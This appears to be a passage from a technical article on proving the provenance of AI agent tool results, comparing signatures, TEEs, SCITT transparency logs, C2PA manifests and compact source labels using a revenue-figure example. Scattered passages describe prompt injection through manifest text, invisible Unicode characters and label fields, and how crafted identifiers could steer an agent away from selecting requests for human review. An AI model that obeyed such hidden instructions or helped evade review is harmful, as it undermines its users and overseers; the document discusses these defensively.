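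A measurement identifies code but doesn't show what the code does, so someone has to review the source code and rebuild it to confirm that it gives the same measurement. The measurement may also miss the leftover setting in fault C. That setting may be outside the measured program, in which case the measurement would be the same for the live and the test database. To expose the fault, the developer has to put the database's address and certificate into the measured code, or make the code report the connection it used.

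*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes Confidential MCP and an open-source implementation, cMCP, which puts a gateway inside a TEE. The gateway checks every tool call against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. The attestation includes a digest of the policy, and a signed record lists the tools called and the decisions made.

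An attested gateway would help with fault A, because code that changed 41.8 to 48.1 would have a different measurement from the approved version. It doesn't help with faults B or C. cMCP currently attests only the gateway, and Siddique describes attesting the tool server as later work. By default, cMCP signs one record per session. An agent that checks a figure before paying a bonus would need the optional setting that signs a record for each call.

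Siddique also concedes that TEEs are vulnerable to physical attack. In a demonstration called TEE.fail, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems by placing a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. An attacker with such a key can sign an attestation for code that never ran in a TEE.

Siddique's guarantee therefore assumes an attacker without physical access. That is a serious restriction here, because a vendor that runs the revenue tool on its own computers has physical access, and the vendor is the party the host doesn't want to trust. If the vendor rents the computers from a cloud provider, the host has to trust the provider instead. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats custody of the hardware as a separate matter that needs its own verifiable statement.

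### A log that exposes rewriting

Any of these proofs can go missing, and a party that holds its own signing key can write a new version of an old record. A transparency log makes both detectable because it is a list whose operator can add entries but can't remove or change them without leaving evidence. Browsers already rely on such logs for web certificates, and the Sigstore project runs one for software signatures.

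The IETF's general design is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. An issuer, such as the revenue tool's operator, signs a statement and submits it to a log service. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its own admission rules, adds it to the log and returns a signed proof that the log contains it. SCITT's term for this proof is "receipt", but it is not evidence of a tool call.

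The proof usually comes from a Merkle tree, with log entries in place of table rows. A proof from a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 digests, and the host can check it without contacting the log. Auditors can replay the log to confirm that nothing has disappeared. If a dishonest service shows the company one history and the auditor another, the two can detect this by comparing the signed roots they received.

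Suppose the tool's operator logs a signed record of every call. If the record of fault C names the test database, the operator can't later replace it with one that names the live ledgers. The operator also can't drop the latest record, which a hash chain alone would allow. The host has to require a log receipt before accepting each result, because a record that nobody submitted won't appear in the log.

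The log doesn't check whether the first entry is true. Under fault C, it would preserve a hard-coded "live ledger" label along with a valid proof. Under fault B, it keeps the 0.95 and records a later correction to 0.85 as a new entry. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this limit: "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable."

Birkholz and colleagues let an issuer log a hash in place of confidential data. The issuer can add a secret random value before hashing to stop outsiders from guessing the data, as they could with an XAIP receipt.

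The SCITT architecture became a Proposed Standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page. A companion standard, the IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, defines a common format for the proofs. By late November, the interface programs use to submit statements was still with the IETF's editors, and another receipt format was due for review in December.

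The SCITT architecture document uses examples from software supply chains but says the architecture also applies to other kinds of statement. There is no agreed format for tool results yet, so two vendors could both log their tool calls in SCITT and still use incompatible records. The page lists 39 related documents, 15 of which have "agent" in their titles, though one of those 15 only announces that it has been discontinued. They are individual drafts that the working group has not adopted.

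### Comparing the costs and the trust required

| Method | Whom the host must trust | What the source must do | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source signature | the source | sign its data, and build a tree if tools select rows | one signature, plus about 20 digests for one row in a million |
| TLS proof | the source, and the notary unless the host takes that part | offer a compatible TLS connection | roughly 1 to 15 seconds in the tests above, and about 30 MB of upload in MPC mode |
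| TEE | the source, the chip maker, the reviewer of the code and whoever has physical access | nothing | little delay, but special hardware and a code review |
| Transparency log | the signer of the entry, and the log service to the extent that nobody audits it | nothing, unless it logs its own statements | about 30 digests for a log of a billion entries |

The source appears in the first three rows because no proof of origin can show that a rate is right. To catch fault B, the host still needs a second source for the rate. It could stop the payment if the two rates differ by more than, say, 1 per cent, but this check fails if both services bought their rates from the same supplier.

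## Do C2PA content credentials suit tool results?

A source that signs its data needs a format for the signature, and recipients who don't know the source need a way to find out who owns the signing key. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body under the Linux Foundation, provides both for images, video, audio and documents. It calls its signed record a manifest or content credential. A camera can write a manifest into a photo when it takes the picture, and an editing program can add another when someone crops the photo.

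Agents receive such files too, because an MCP tool result can contain images, audio and links. Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) defines "file" to include data that a program generates on request, so even the bare revenue figure could have a manifest.

Suppose the finance department runs a chart service. It draws the region's quarterly revenue as a bar chart, prints the total of 41.8 million euros on it and signs the PNG file. The agent's chart tool fetches the file and returns it.

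### Assertions, claim and claim signature

*C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) describes the three parts of a manifest. One part consists of assertions, which are labeled statements about the file. Every manifest needs an assertion that lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and another that ties the manifest to the file's bytes. C2PA defines about 20 standard assertions, and anyone can add others under their own domain name.

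The claim lists the assertions with a digest of each. The claim signature covers the claim, so a change to any assertion makes validation fail. In simplified notation, the chart's manifest could look like this:

```
assertions
  c2pa.actions.v2        created by the chart service
  c2pa.hash.data         digest of the file's bytes
  com.example.revenue    ledgers: EUR 14.3m, EUR 10.5m, USD 20.0m
                         region: North, quarter: 2026-Q3
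                         database: live
  com.example.rate       EUR 0.85 per USD

claim
  created_assertions     c2pa.actions.v2, c2pa.hash.data,
                         com.example.revenue
  gathered_assertions    com.example.rate

claim signature          made with the chart service's private key
```

The two assertions that begin with `com.example` were made up for this example. C2PA has no standard assertion for an exchange rate or a database name, and the manifest would still be valid without these two.

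The claim has two lists because a signer may not want to take responsibility for everything in the manifest. C2PA's implementation guidance advises signers to put the statements they take responsibility for under `created_assertions` and the rest under `gathered_assertions`. The rate comes from an outside company, so the chart service lists it as gathered. The service can also mark the rate's source as `remoteProvider.external` and add the server's address. Under fault B, an investigator would then find the 0.95 and its supplier in the manifest.

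### The binding to the file's bytes

The assertion that ties a manifest to its file is the hard binding. In the simplest version it contains a digest of the file, which creates a small puzzle, because the manifest is usually inside the file. Writing the digest into the file would change the digest. The hash therefore skips the bytes that hold the manifest. The specification's example skips 4,213 bytes:

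```
bytes 0 to 9,959           hashed
bytes 9,960 to 14,172      skipped (manifest)
bytes 14,173 to the end    hashed
```

C2PA lists the ranges of a file to skip when hashing and hashes the rest. If it listed the ranges to hash instead, an attacker could add content elsewhere in the file and change the picture while the digest still matched. For PNG and similar formats, C2PA recommends a variant that hashes the file's named sections separately.

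The skipped ranges may also contain metadata, such as the image's rotation. The program that makes the manifest must ensure that nothing an attacker writes there could change how someone interprets the file. A caption such as "Region North, third quarter" should therefore stay inside the hashed part. If the program skipped it and the host gave the model the caption along with the picture, an attacker could change North to South without breaking the binding.

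### Ingredients

A manifest can refer to other files that went into the current one, which C2PA calls ingredients. There are three kinds:

| Ingredient | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | `parentOf` | the full-size chart from which someone made a smaller copy |
| Component | `componentOf` | the chart on a page of the quarterly report |
| Input | `inputTo` | the chart that a model read before it wrote a summary |

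An ingredient can have its own manifest, which can list further ingredients. The program that adds an ingredient validates the ingredient's manifest and records the result in the new manifest. The history may still have gaps, because someone can edit a file with software that doesn't support C2PA, and a later program can sign the edited file as it finds it.

### Certificates, trust lists and time-stamps

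The chart service's public key comes in an X.509 certificate, the type that websites use. A certificate authority signs the certificate, and C2PA maintains a trust list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a manifest "valid" if it is intact and matches its file, and "trusted" if its signer's certificate also comes from an authority on the list.

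C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025 to assess products and certificate authorities. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed and others were waiting. C2PA (2026) claimed in a February announcement that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of content credentials. The two figures count different things, but a host that accepts only "trusted" files may reject many genuine ones.

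Since version 2.0 of the specification, the trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software, not for people or organisations. A "trusted" result therefore identifies the product that signed the chart, but doesn't show that the finance department approved the figure. The department can add an identity assertion, in which it signs the hard binding with its own credential. Validators can also use their own trust lists, which is probably easier for a company that wants its agents to accept its own chart service.

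A manifest without a time-stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. To prevent this, an independent time-stamp authority can sign a statement that the manifest existed at a particular moment. A validator can then confirm, years later, that the manifest was signed while the certificate was valid. The signer can obtain the time-stamp when signing or add it later, before the certificate expires.

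C2PA has no counterpart to the five-minute limit in the MCPS draft, because a photograph should remain verifiable for decades. This long verification period helps an auditor but makes replay easier. To avoid accepting an old chart, the host has to compare the region and quarter in the signed assertions with the ones it requested.

### A trusted manifest with a wrong figure

C2PA is explicit that validation does not establish whether the provenance data is true. Validation tests whether the manifest is well formed and unaltered, whether it belongs to the file and whether its signer is on a trust list. If the chart service has a listed certificate, the three faults give these results:

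| Case | Total on the chart | Validation result |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 41.8 | trusted |
| Fault A: the gateway repaints the total | 48.1 | invalid |
| Fault A: the gateway also removes the manifest | 48.1 | no content credentials found |
| Fault A: the gateway edits the chart with a listed program | 48.1 | trusted, with an edit in the history |
| Fault B | 43.8 | trusted |
| Fault C | 39.6 | trusted |

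The fourth row matters because many people can use a listed editing program. An attacker could open the chart in one, replace the total and export a file with a new, trusted manifest. The program should record that it opened and edited an existing chart, but the host can detect the change only if it reads those actions and checks which product signed last. A host that accepts any trusted file would accept 48.1.

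Fault C passes validation because the chart service signs with the same certificate whichever database it reads. A custom assertion with the database name would expose the fault, unless the name is hard-coded.

Signing systems are another weak point. According to the implementation guidance, an attacker who obtains a signing key, or misuses a service that signs for its users, can produce manifests that pass validation but contain false information. If the chart service signs whatever numbers a logged-in employee enters, the reliability of the signed data depends on those employees.

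*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a white paper by Golaszewski et al. (2026), calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures. An agent that pays a bonus based on a signed revenue chart is a similar use.

### From a signed chart to a number in the context

The chart's manifest describes one particular file. On the way to the model, the chart may stop being that file:

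| Step | Does the binding hold? | What a new manifest would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns the chart unchanged | yes | nothing, because the original manifest still applies |
| The host resizes the chart | no | the original as parent, the resizing, a digest of the new file |
| A model reads the chart into text | no | the chart as input, the model's role, a digest of the text |

In the first step, MCP carries the image as encoded text, and decoding it restores the same bytes. The host can validate the manifest at this point, but only if it receives the file itself. An agent that works through a web browser often gets screenshots instead, and a screenshot of the chart has the right pixels but no manifest.

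The host may then shrink the chart to fit the model's limit on image size. The smaller chart still shows 41.8, but its bytes differ, so the hard binding fails just as it would after an attack. C2PA calls such a copy a rendition and treats the resizing as a change that doesn't affect the meaning.

The resizing program has to sign a new manifest to restore a valid binding, as in C2PA's example of a newspaper that crops a photo. The new manifest contains a digest of the new file and a `c2pa.opened` action that points to the original as parent, followed by an action for the change. Version 2.3 added an action for proportional resizing.

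A later reader can check the digest in this new manifest but not the one in the original, because the full-size file is no longer there. The reader can still check the original's signature and the resizing program's statement that the original passed validation, but has to trust the program to have only resized the chart. A host that validates the original, resizes it in memory and passes it to its own model doesn't need a new manifest, because the manifest would only assure the host of what it did itself. It should keep the original file so that others can check it later.

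C2PA also has soft bindings, which can survive resizing. One type is an invisible watermark in the picture. The other is a fingerprint, a value computed from the visible content that stays nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. Software can use either one to find a stored copy of a lost manifest. However, an altered chart could match the original's fingerprint, because replacing 41.8 with 48.1 changes very few pixels. C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches, and forbids using soft bindings in place of the hard binding.

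In the last step, a model reads the chart and writes "Revenue in the North region was 41.8 million euros." This sentence is new content, and the chart's manifest does not cover its bytes. A manifest for the sentence would need to include a `c2pa.created` action with a source type for AI-generated content and list the chart as an `inputTo` ingredient. It could also identify the model.

If the model misread the total as 47.8, the new manifest would still be valid. An auditor could trace it back to the chart and find the mistake, but the agent would already have made the payment. The host can catch the misreading sooner by comparing the sentence with the signed ledger amounts, which doesn't require a manifest for the sentence.

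### Who performs the check

The deployment guidance mainly describes ways for people to check credentials. Someone can upload a file to a free website, verify.contentauthenticity.org, and see who signed it, when and with what tool. LinkedIn, YouTube and the US Department of Defense's media service display credentials next to pictures or videos. The guidance gives no example of an AI assistant that validates a file before its model uses it.

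An agent's host could run the same kind of validation in software when the chart arrives, then give the model the outcome instead of the manifest. The model can't validate the chart itself, because it would have to hash the file, perform the signature's elliptic-curve arithmetic and check the certificate against a current trust list. A model that only reads an image may not have access to the file's bytes.

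The host should also be careful about which parts of a manifest it copies into the context, because some fields contain free text from users. C2PA advises software that displays these fields to filter out characters that could inject code into a web page. A model has a similar weakness. An attacker could write instructions to it in the description of an edit, and the signature would still be valid because the text had not changed since it was signed.

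### Three ways to attach a manifest to text

Most tool results are text. C2PA's documents from 2025 treated text as a format that couldn't contain a manifest, but version 2.3 of the specification added a way to embed one in plain text. The deployment guidance of July 2026 lists 2.4 as the current version. According to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 defines three methods.

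For web pages, the manifest goes into the page's `<head>`, either as encoded data in a `<script>` element or as a link to a manifest elsewhere. The link is the preferred form:

```html
<link rel="c2pa-manifest" href="https://example.com/revenue.c2pa">
```

A tool that fetches web pages for an agent often removes everything except the readable text. This discards the link to the C2PA manifest and changes the bytes, so the tool has to validate the page before converting it.

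For structured text, such as source code or configuration files, the manifest goes into a block with fixed markers at each end. The block sits in a comment or in the front matter, a header section at the top of some documents. It contains either a link or the whole manifest in encoded form. A revenue result in YAML, a format for structured data, could begin like this:

```yaml
# -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- https://example.com/revenue.c2pa -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----
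region: North
quarter: 2026-Q3
revenue_eur_millions: 41.8
```

This would suit many tool results, but they are usually in JSON, which has no comments. The server could switch to YAML or put the link in a custom JSON field, but other companies' validators wouldn't look for the link in that field.

For plain text, the manifest becomes a series of invisible characters at the end of the text. These characters are variation selectors, which normally follow a visible character and choose between its forms, such as a black heart and a red emoji heart. The Unicode character standard has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so each byte of the manifest can become one selector.

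Encypher's software can extract the manifest and return it separately from the clean text. It reports an error if it finds two manifests in one text, so a host has to validate each tool result before joining several into one context. The manifest is at the end of the text, so a host that shortens a long result by cutting off the end also removes the manifest.

Invisible characters can also break a JSON result. JSON allows only spaces, tabs and line breaks after the closing bracket, so a strict parser will reject `{"revenue_eur_millions": 41.8}` if variation selectors follow it. The host has to remove them before parsing the result.

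Encypher says that it wrote C2PA's text specification and that its library is the official reference implementation. The library is free, but the company sells a service that manages keys, signs text and verifies it, so it has a financial interest in its claim that the invisible manifest survives copying and pasting.

### The size of an invisible manifest

In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, 16 of the variation selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If all byte values are equally common in the manifest, the average is:

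(16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256 = 3.94 bytes

A 10,000-byte manifest with evenly distributed byte values therefore becomes about 39,400 bytes of invisible text. Real manifests contain runs of zeros as padding, which could make the encoded text somewhat smaller, but it always takes between 30,000 and 40,000 bytes. The structured method encodes an embedded manifest in base64, which needs only about 13,300 characters because it turns every three bytes into four visible characters.

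The revenue result `{"revenue_eur_millions": 41.8}` is 30 bytes long. Embedding a manifest of 4,213 bytes, the size of the specification's example, would add about 16,600 invisible bytes.

The number of tokens the manifest takes up depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Some tokenizers break characters that aren't in their vocabulary into single bytes. In the worst case, each of those bytes becomes a token, and the 10,000-byte manifest takes up about 39,400 tokens of the context. These tokens wouldn't help the model, because it can't verify a signature by reading it, and a forged manifest would look much the same as a genuine one.

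Hosts may also remove invisible characters for security, because variation selectors can encode any bytes, including instructions to the model that a human reviewer wouldn't see. Removing them protects the agent but also deletes the manifest. A host can avoid this by extracting and validating the manifest before it removes the characters and passes the text to the model.

### The objection from Unicode experts

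Constable and Hadley (2026) raised the method with the Unicode Technical Committee, which maintains the Unicode standard, in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (document L2/26-042, 13 January). They argue that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that violates the standard. Unicode has binding rules for which sequences may contain a variation selector, and a long run of selectors encoding binary data doesn't follow them. They concede that the relevant section doesn't explicitly mention conformance, and ask whether the standard is clear enough.

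C2PA says it chose variation selectors to embed manifests in text because they are "specifically designed to be visually non-rendering" and are still valid Unicode. Programs can continue to treat the text as plain text, and the manifest stays attached when someone copies the text.

The committee had already discussed a different proposal, for two invisible control characters to mark AI-generated text. A Unicode working group objected that such information belongs in a higher layer, such as HTML, and that control characters can disrupt searching and text display. Unicode has abandoned similar schemes, including invisible language tags. But Constable and Hadley doubt that the working group's argument would have persuaded C2PA, because C2PA's design places the selectors where they are unlikely to cause those problems.

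They suggest that the European Union's AI Act may explain the urgency. Its Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a machine-readable way. Legislators may expect this to apply to a plain text file, but Unicode specialists would assume it requires a structured format. Marking content as AI-generated serves a different purpose from checking a revenue figure. A publisher that has to label an article can accept several thousand invisible bytes more easily than an agent that reads hundreds of short results.

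Constable and Hadley asked whether Unicode should seek closer contact with C2PA, but made no formal proposal. C2PA kept the method in version 2.4, alongside the separate methods for HTML and structured text.

### A manifest outside the result

C2PA also allows the server to store a manifest in a separate file from the content it describes and send a link to it, much as PROV-AQ does for a PROV record. For a JSON result, this avoids the need for invisible characters or for comments, which JSON doesn't support. The digest in the manifest still covers the content's exact bytes, so a change from 41.8 to 48.1 would make validation fail. The tool server could put the link in the MCP result's metadata, under a name that it and the host agree on.

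Following a link also carries a risk. The owner of the address can see the request, so an attacker could use a link to learn when an agent has processed a document. The host should fetch manifests only from addresses it already knows.

Signing each result would also go against C2PA's implementation guidance. It recommends creating manifests as rarely as possible, at significant moments such as a file's creation or export, because signing takes work and may require requests to online services. A chart that the finance department publishes quarterly fits this pattern, as does a PDF report that many agents read. For a figure that a database query returns in two seconds, the HTTP signatures described earlier protect against fault A with a few short headers.

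## How much of each record fits in a model's context?

Every record so far, even a bare digest, is longer than the revenue result it describes. A record that the host puts into the context usually stays there for the rest of the task and takes up room that other results could use.

The counts below are for the revenue example, with optional spaces and line breaks removed from the JSON. The PROV-JSON record contains the 21 statements shown earlier in PROV-N. The OpenLineage count leaves out the two schema addresses. The C2PA count is for the specification's 4,213-byte example manifest, encoded in base64.

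| Item | Characters | What the model can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue result | 30 | read and use the figure |
| PROV-JSON record | about 1,800 | read the amounts, the rate and the database name |
| OpenLineage event | about 1,130 | read the names of the tables and columns |
| C2PA manifest | about 5,620 | pass it to a program that decodes and validates it |
| Ed25519 signature, base64url | 86 | pass it to a program that checks it |
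| SHA-256 digest | 64 in hexadecimal, 43 in base64url | pass it to a program that recomputes it |
| W3C `traceparent` | 55 | pass it on, so that engineers can find the log entries |
| Handle | 8 | use it to request the full record |
| Source label | 34 | read where the figure came from |

The source label in the last row is `source: finance-live, rate-service`. The PROV-JSON record is about 60 times as long as the result, and the manifest is almost 190 times as long. The manifest would take up even more bytes as invisible characters in plain text than in base64.

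Character counts give only a rough idea of token counts, because a tokenizer often has a single token for a common word but splits a random string into many short pieces. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* compares two versions of a result from Slack, a messaging service. The detailed version, which includes identifiers for the thread, the channel and the users, takes 206 tokens. The concise version has only the thread's content and takes 72. The model needs the rest of the detailed version, almost two-thirds of it, only if it makes a further call with those identifiers.

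### Reading a record and checking it

A model can connect `finance-test` with a test database, or compare a rate of 0.95 with another rate in its context. It can't interpret a digest or a signature just by reading it, because the characters have no meaning until a program computes with them.

As with the chart's manifest, the model can't reliably do that computation itself. Even for the 30-character revenue result, SHA-256 takes 64 rounds of additions and bit operations on 32-bit numbers, and checking an Ed25519 signature requires arithmetic on numbers about 77 decimal digits long. The model might produce 64 plausible hexadecimal characters or write that the signature is valid, and a reader couldn't tell from the text whether it had checked anything.

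The model can call code that does the calculation correctly, but it might change the signed bytes when it retypes them as an argument. It is safer for the host to run the check on the original message and give the model only the outcome.

### A compact design

For the revenue tool, the host can replace the record with one line of text:

1. The tool server returns the figure with its provenance, including the name of the database it read and the exchange rate, and signs the whole message.
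2. The host checks the signature and stores the message, the signature and the time of the check outside the context.
3. The host gives the stored record a handle and writes the source, the result of the check and the handle next to the figure.
4. If the model or a person needs more detail, a second tool takes the handle and returns the record.

Without a fault, the model would read:

```
41.8 [source: finance-live, rate-service; signature: valid; record: 3f9a1c07]
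```

The part in brackets is 72 characters long. The second tool, here called `get_record`, could also return only part of the record. A request for the inputs of `3f9a1c07` might give:

```
ledgers: EUR 14.3m, EUR 10.5m, USD 20.0m; rate: 0.85 from rate-service
```

Anthropic recommends a similar choice for tools in general, through a parameter that lets the agent ask for a "concise" or "detailed" response. It also limits tool responses in Claude Code, its coding agent, to 25,000 tokens by default. A record tool needs a similar limit, because the record for a total computed from thousands of invoices could be very long.

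The saving depends on how often the agent opens a record. With 100 results of this kind, full PROV-JSON records would add 180,000 characters to the context, while the short lines would add 7,200. If each lookup returned a full record of 1,800 characters, the short lines would stop saving space once the agent had opened 96 of the 100 records. This estimate leaves out the lookup calls and the description of the second tool, which the model also has to read.

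*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2025) describes a prototype with a similar store, a provenance ledger in the in-memory database Redis. Each entry contains the type of source, its trustworthiness, the kind of data and a small hash of the content. Using a hash avoids storing sensitive text, but an investigator can't recover the exchange rate from it, so a store for the revenue tool would have to keep the record itself and restrict access to it.

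### The line for each fault

With this design, the three faults would give the following lines:

```
no fault   41.8 [source: finance-live, rate-service; signature: valid; record: 3f9a1c07]
fault A    figure withheld [source: unconfirmed; signature: invalid; record: b4e80d52]
fault B    43.8 [source: finance-live, rate-service; signature: valid; record: 70c2f9a6]
fault C    39.6 [source: finance-test, rate-service; signature: valid; record: e15d8b3c]
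```

Under fault A, the host withholds 48.1 from the model, which may otherwise use the number despite the warning. The source is "unconfirmed" because a gateway that changed the figure could also have changed the database name. The host still stores the message so that an investigator can compare it with the server's log.

The line for fault C names the test database if the server reads the name from its actual connection. If the model overlooked the name, a fixed rule in the host, like the one suggested for PROV records, could still block the payment.

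Fault B is invisible in this format. Its line differs from the correct one only in the figure and the handle, so the model has no reason to open the record. If the host has a second source for the exchange rate, it can compare the two and add the result:

```
43.8 [source: finance-live, rate-service; signature: valid;
      rate 0.95, second source 0.85; record: 70c2f9a6]
```

This adds about 30 characters. The host could leave them out when the rates agree, so only the doubtful results have longer lines.

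The model must also be able to tell the host's line from text inside a tool result, because a web page could contain the words "signature: valid" and an invented handle. For the revenue result, the host can parse the number and write the whole line itself. For longer text, the host can put its line in a fixed place outside the result and remove or alter any imitation inside the result. Source names should come from a list the host maintains, because an attacker could otherwise write instructions to the model in the database-name field.

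### How well do models copy identifiers?

To open a record, the model has to reproduce the handle exactly in its next tool call. Models increasingly have to do this with other identifiers too. According to *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary tool argument.

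Anthropic advises developers to keep low-level identifiers out of tool results where possible because, in its experience, agents handle names much better than cryptic codes. It reports that replacing random UUIDs (standard 36-character identifiers) with meaningful names, or even with numbers counting up from 0, "significantly improves Claude's precision in retrieval tasks by reducing hallucinations". The guidance supports using short identifiers, but it doesn't show how often long ones cause errors. It gives no error rates, names no model version for this finding and doesn't separate copying errors from other mistakes.

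Other evidence is less direct. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), two small models chose the right tool and filled in its query field but failed to carry over the full search term when it had several words. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most of the models it tested regularly put incorrect values into tool calls. watt-tool-70B, one of the larger models, made fully correct calls in 91.2 per cent of cases. A wrong value can come from misunderstanding the request as well as from bad copying, so neither result gives an error rate for handles. A developer would have to measure that rate with her own model and tools.

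The type of identifier matters too. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists the kinds found in public tool documentation, including sequential ticket numbers, time-based identifiers, and random strings. A UUIDv7 identifier begins with a timestamp in milliseconds, so two results from the same second will usually have the same first nine digits, which could make them easier to confuse.

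Counters are probably the easiest to copy, but their errors are harder to notice. If the host numbers 1,000 records from 0 to 999, almost any wrong number in that range opens another record. If it uses random eight-digit hexadecimal handles, a random wrong handle has only about a 1 in 4.3 million chance of matching one of the other 999, so the lookup nearly always fails and the agent can try again. Random handles don't help if the model copies the wrong handle from elsewhere in its context, but the host can catch many of these errors by comparing the figure the model cites with the one in the record.

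The identifier can also affect what an agent decides to check. In an experiment in the same paper on random choice, an agent using GPT-6 Sol had to select requests for human review, and it selected none of the 989 whose identifiers met neither of two rules. A sender who knew the rules and could choose identifiers could therefore avoid review. If a company wants random checks of its tool records, the host should select them with a random number generator and create the handles itself. Otherwise a tool's operator could try to choose handles that the agent is unlikely to open.

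### How long should a handle be?

Eight hexadecimal digits allow 16⁸, or about 4.29 billion, different handles. Among 1,000 results there are 499,500 pairs, so the chance that at least two random handles are the same is approximately:

```
(1,000 × 999 / 2) / 16⁸  =  499,500 / 4,294,967,296  ≈  0.012%
```

The host can rule out this small chance by checking whether a new handle is already in use and drawing another if it is.

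A handle made from the first eight digits of a result's SHA-256 digest gives no protection against deliberate matching. An attacker who can vary harmless details of a result, such as a comment, would need about 65,000 attempts to find two results with the same handle, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second. Matching the handle of an existing result would take about 4.3 billion attempts, which is also feasible. The host should therefore use the handle only to find the record, and detect changes with the full digest or signature in its store.

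A short handle must not work as a password either. If it did, with 1,000 stored records, about one random guess in 4.3 million would open one of them, and software can make millions of guesses. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that a handle with unlimited power would only move the risk elsewhere, and recommends limiting its scope, validating it and letting it expire. For revenue records, the lookup tool should check that the caller is allowed to read the record, whatever handle it supplies. The expiry date also has to suit the purpose, because an agent may need its handle for an hour, but an auditor may ask about the bonus a year later.

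### When the host shortens the conversation

During a long task, a host may replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary to free up space. The summary might keep "revenue was 39.6 million" and drop the line that names the test database. The record would still exist, but nothing in the context would lead to it.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) proposes that the software running the agent keep source tags outside the text. Each new item gets a tag for its channel, the person or organisation behind it and the device. Anything made from several items, including summaries and tool calls that the model writes, inherits all their tags, so an attacker's text keeps its tag when the model paraphrases it.

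If the host summarised the revenue result together with a web page, it would keep the tags of both and could write a new source line beside the summary. The rule never removes a tag, so after enough steps most items would have many tags, much as cautious trust labels tend to end up at "low". The host would also have to keep the individual handles so that someone could trace the revenue figure to its source.

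### Where MCP can carry the record

The tool server can put provenance in a result's `_meta` field under a name that includes its own domain:

```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/provenance": {
    "database": "finance-live",
    "rate": 0.85,
    "rate_source": "rate-service"
  }
}
```

The host can read the record in `_meta`, check it and leave it out of the model's context. The signature has to cover `_meta` as well as the figure. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog recommends `_meta` for cases where the same organisation runs the server and the client. Ordinary clients won't act on a field they don't support.

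The structured part of a result can also contain provenance, since the July 2026 version allows any JSON value there. But hosts differ in how they treat this part and the text beside it. The roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026), updated in November, acknowledges that having both has confused developers and led to incompatible implementations, and lists a redesign as planned work. Until then, a record in the structured part might stay out of the model's context in one host and fill it in another. The protocol has an annotation for a piece of content's intended audience, but most developers haven't adopted it, and the maintainers are considering deprecating it.

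The Model Context Protocol specification reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in `_meta` for trace context. A `traceparent` is 55 characters long and contains a version number, a trace identifier, an identifier for the calling step and some flags, separated by hyphens. The model doesn't need this value, so the host can store it with the record, outside the context.

### The proposal for standard trust labels

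SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", is a proposal to add standard labels to Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests and results. Contributors from GitHub and OpenAI wrote it in response to gaps they found while running MCP in production. A November 2025 summary in the discussion of a related proposal, *SEP-1862*, lists labels for private or sensitive data, content from the open world and suspected malicious activity. It also lists an attribution field, which is the closest to a source label. Each item in a list of search results could have its own label.

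The main objection, which applies to any label that a server writes about itself, is that "an untrusted server can lie," as the March post puts it. The post gives the example of a server that declares a tool read-only and then deletes the user's files. When developers proposed the existing tool annotations, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers had asked how a client could use information that it couldn't trust. In response, the specification called every annotation a hint and required clients to distrust it unless they trust the server.

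The post distinguishes between hints, which inform a decision, and contracts, which enforce one. It argues that if a label is useful only when it is true, the guarantee belongs in the authorisation system, the transport or the software that runs the tool. A source label that releases a bonus payment is one example. Trusting the server's operator isn't enough, because even an honest operator's server can have a hard-coded label. Labels are more useful inside a company that runs both the server and the host and can check how the server fills them in.

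SEP-1913 was a draft in March 2026, and in late November the Model Context Protocol's index did not list it among the accepted or final proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* leaves open whether tool responses should have annotations at all. The next version of the protocol is due on 30 March 2027. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) requires proposals to be final two and a half months before a release, so SEP-1913 must be final by mid-January to be included in that version.

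Another November post from the Model Context Protocol describes a draft extension for file transfers that is closer to the compact design. The client sends a file's identifier, type and size in the tool call, with an optional SHA-256 digest, while a large file travels directly to its destination. The model doesn't have to read the file or fill in these details. The extension has no reference implementation yet, and its developers expect the design to change.

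### Marking the source in the model's embeddings

A source label written as text takes up tokens. Researchers have also tried marking the source in the numbers the model uses to represent each token, which adds no tokens.

Before a language model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that is usually thousands long. An ordinary model uses the same embedding for "pay" whether the word comes from the user or from a web page, so it has to infer the source from the surrounding text. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data that the model reads.

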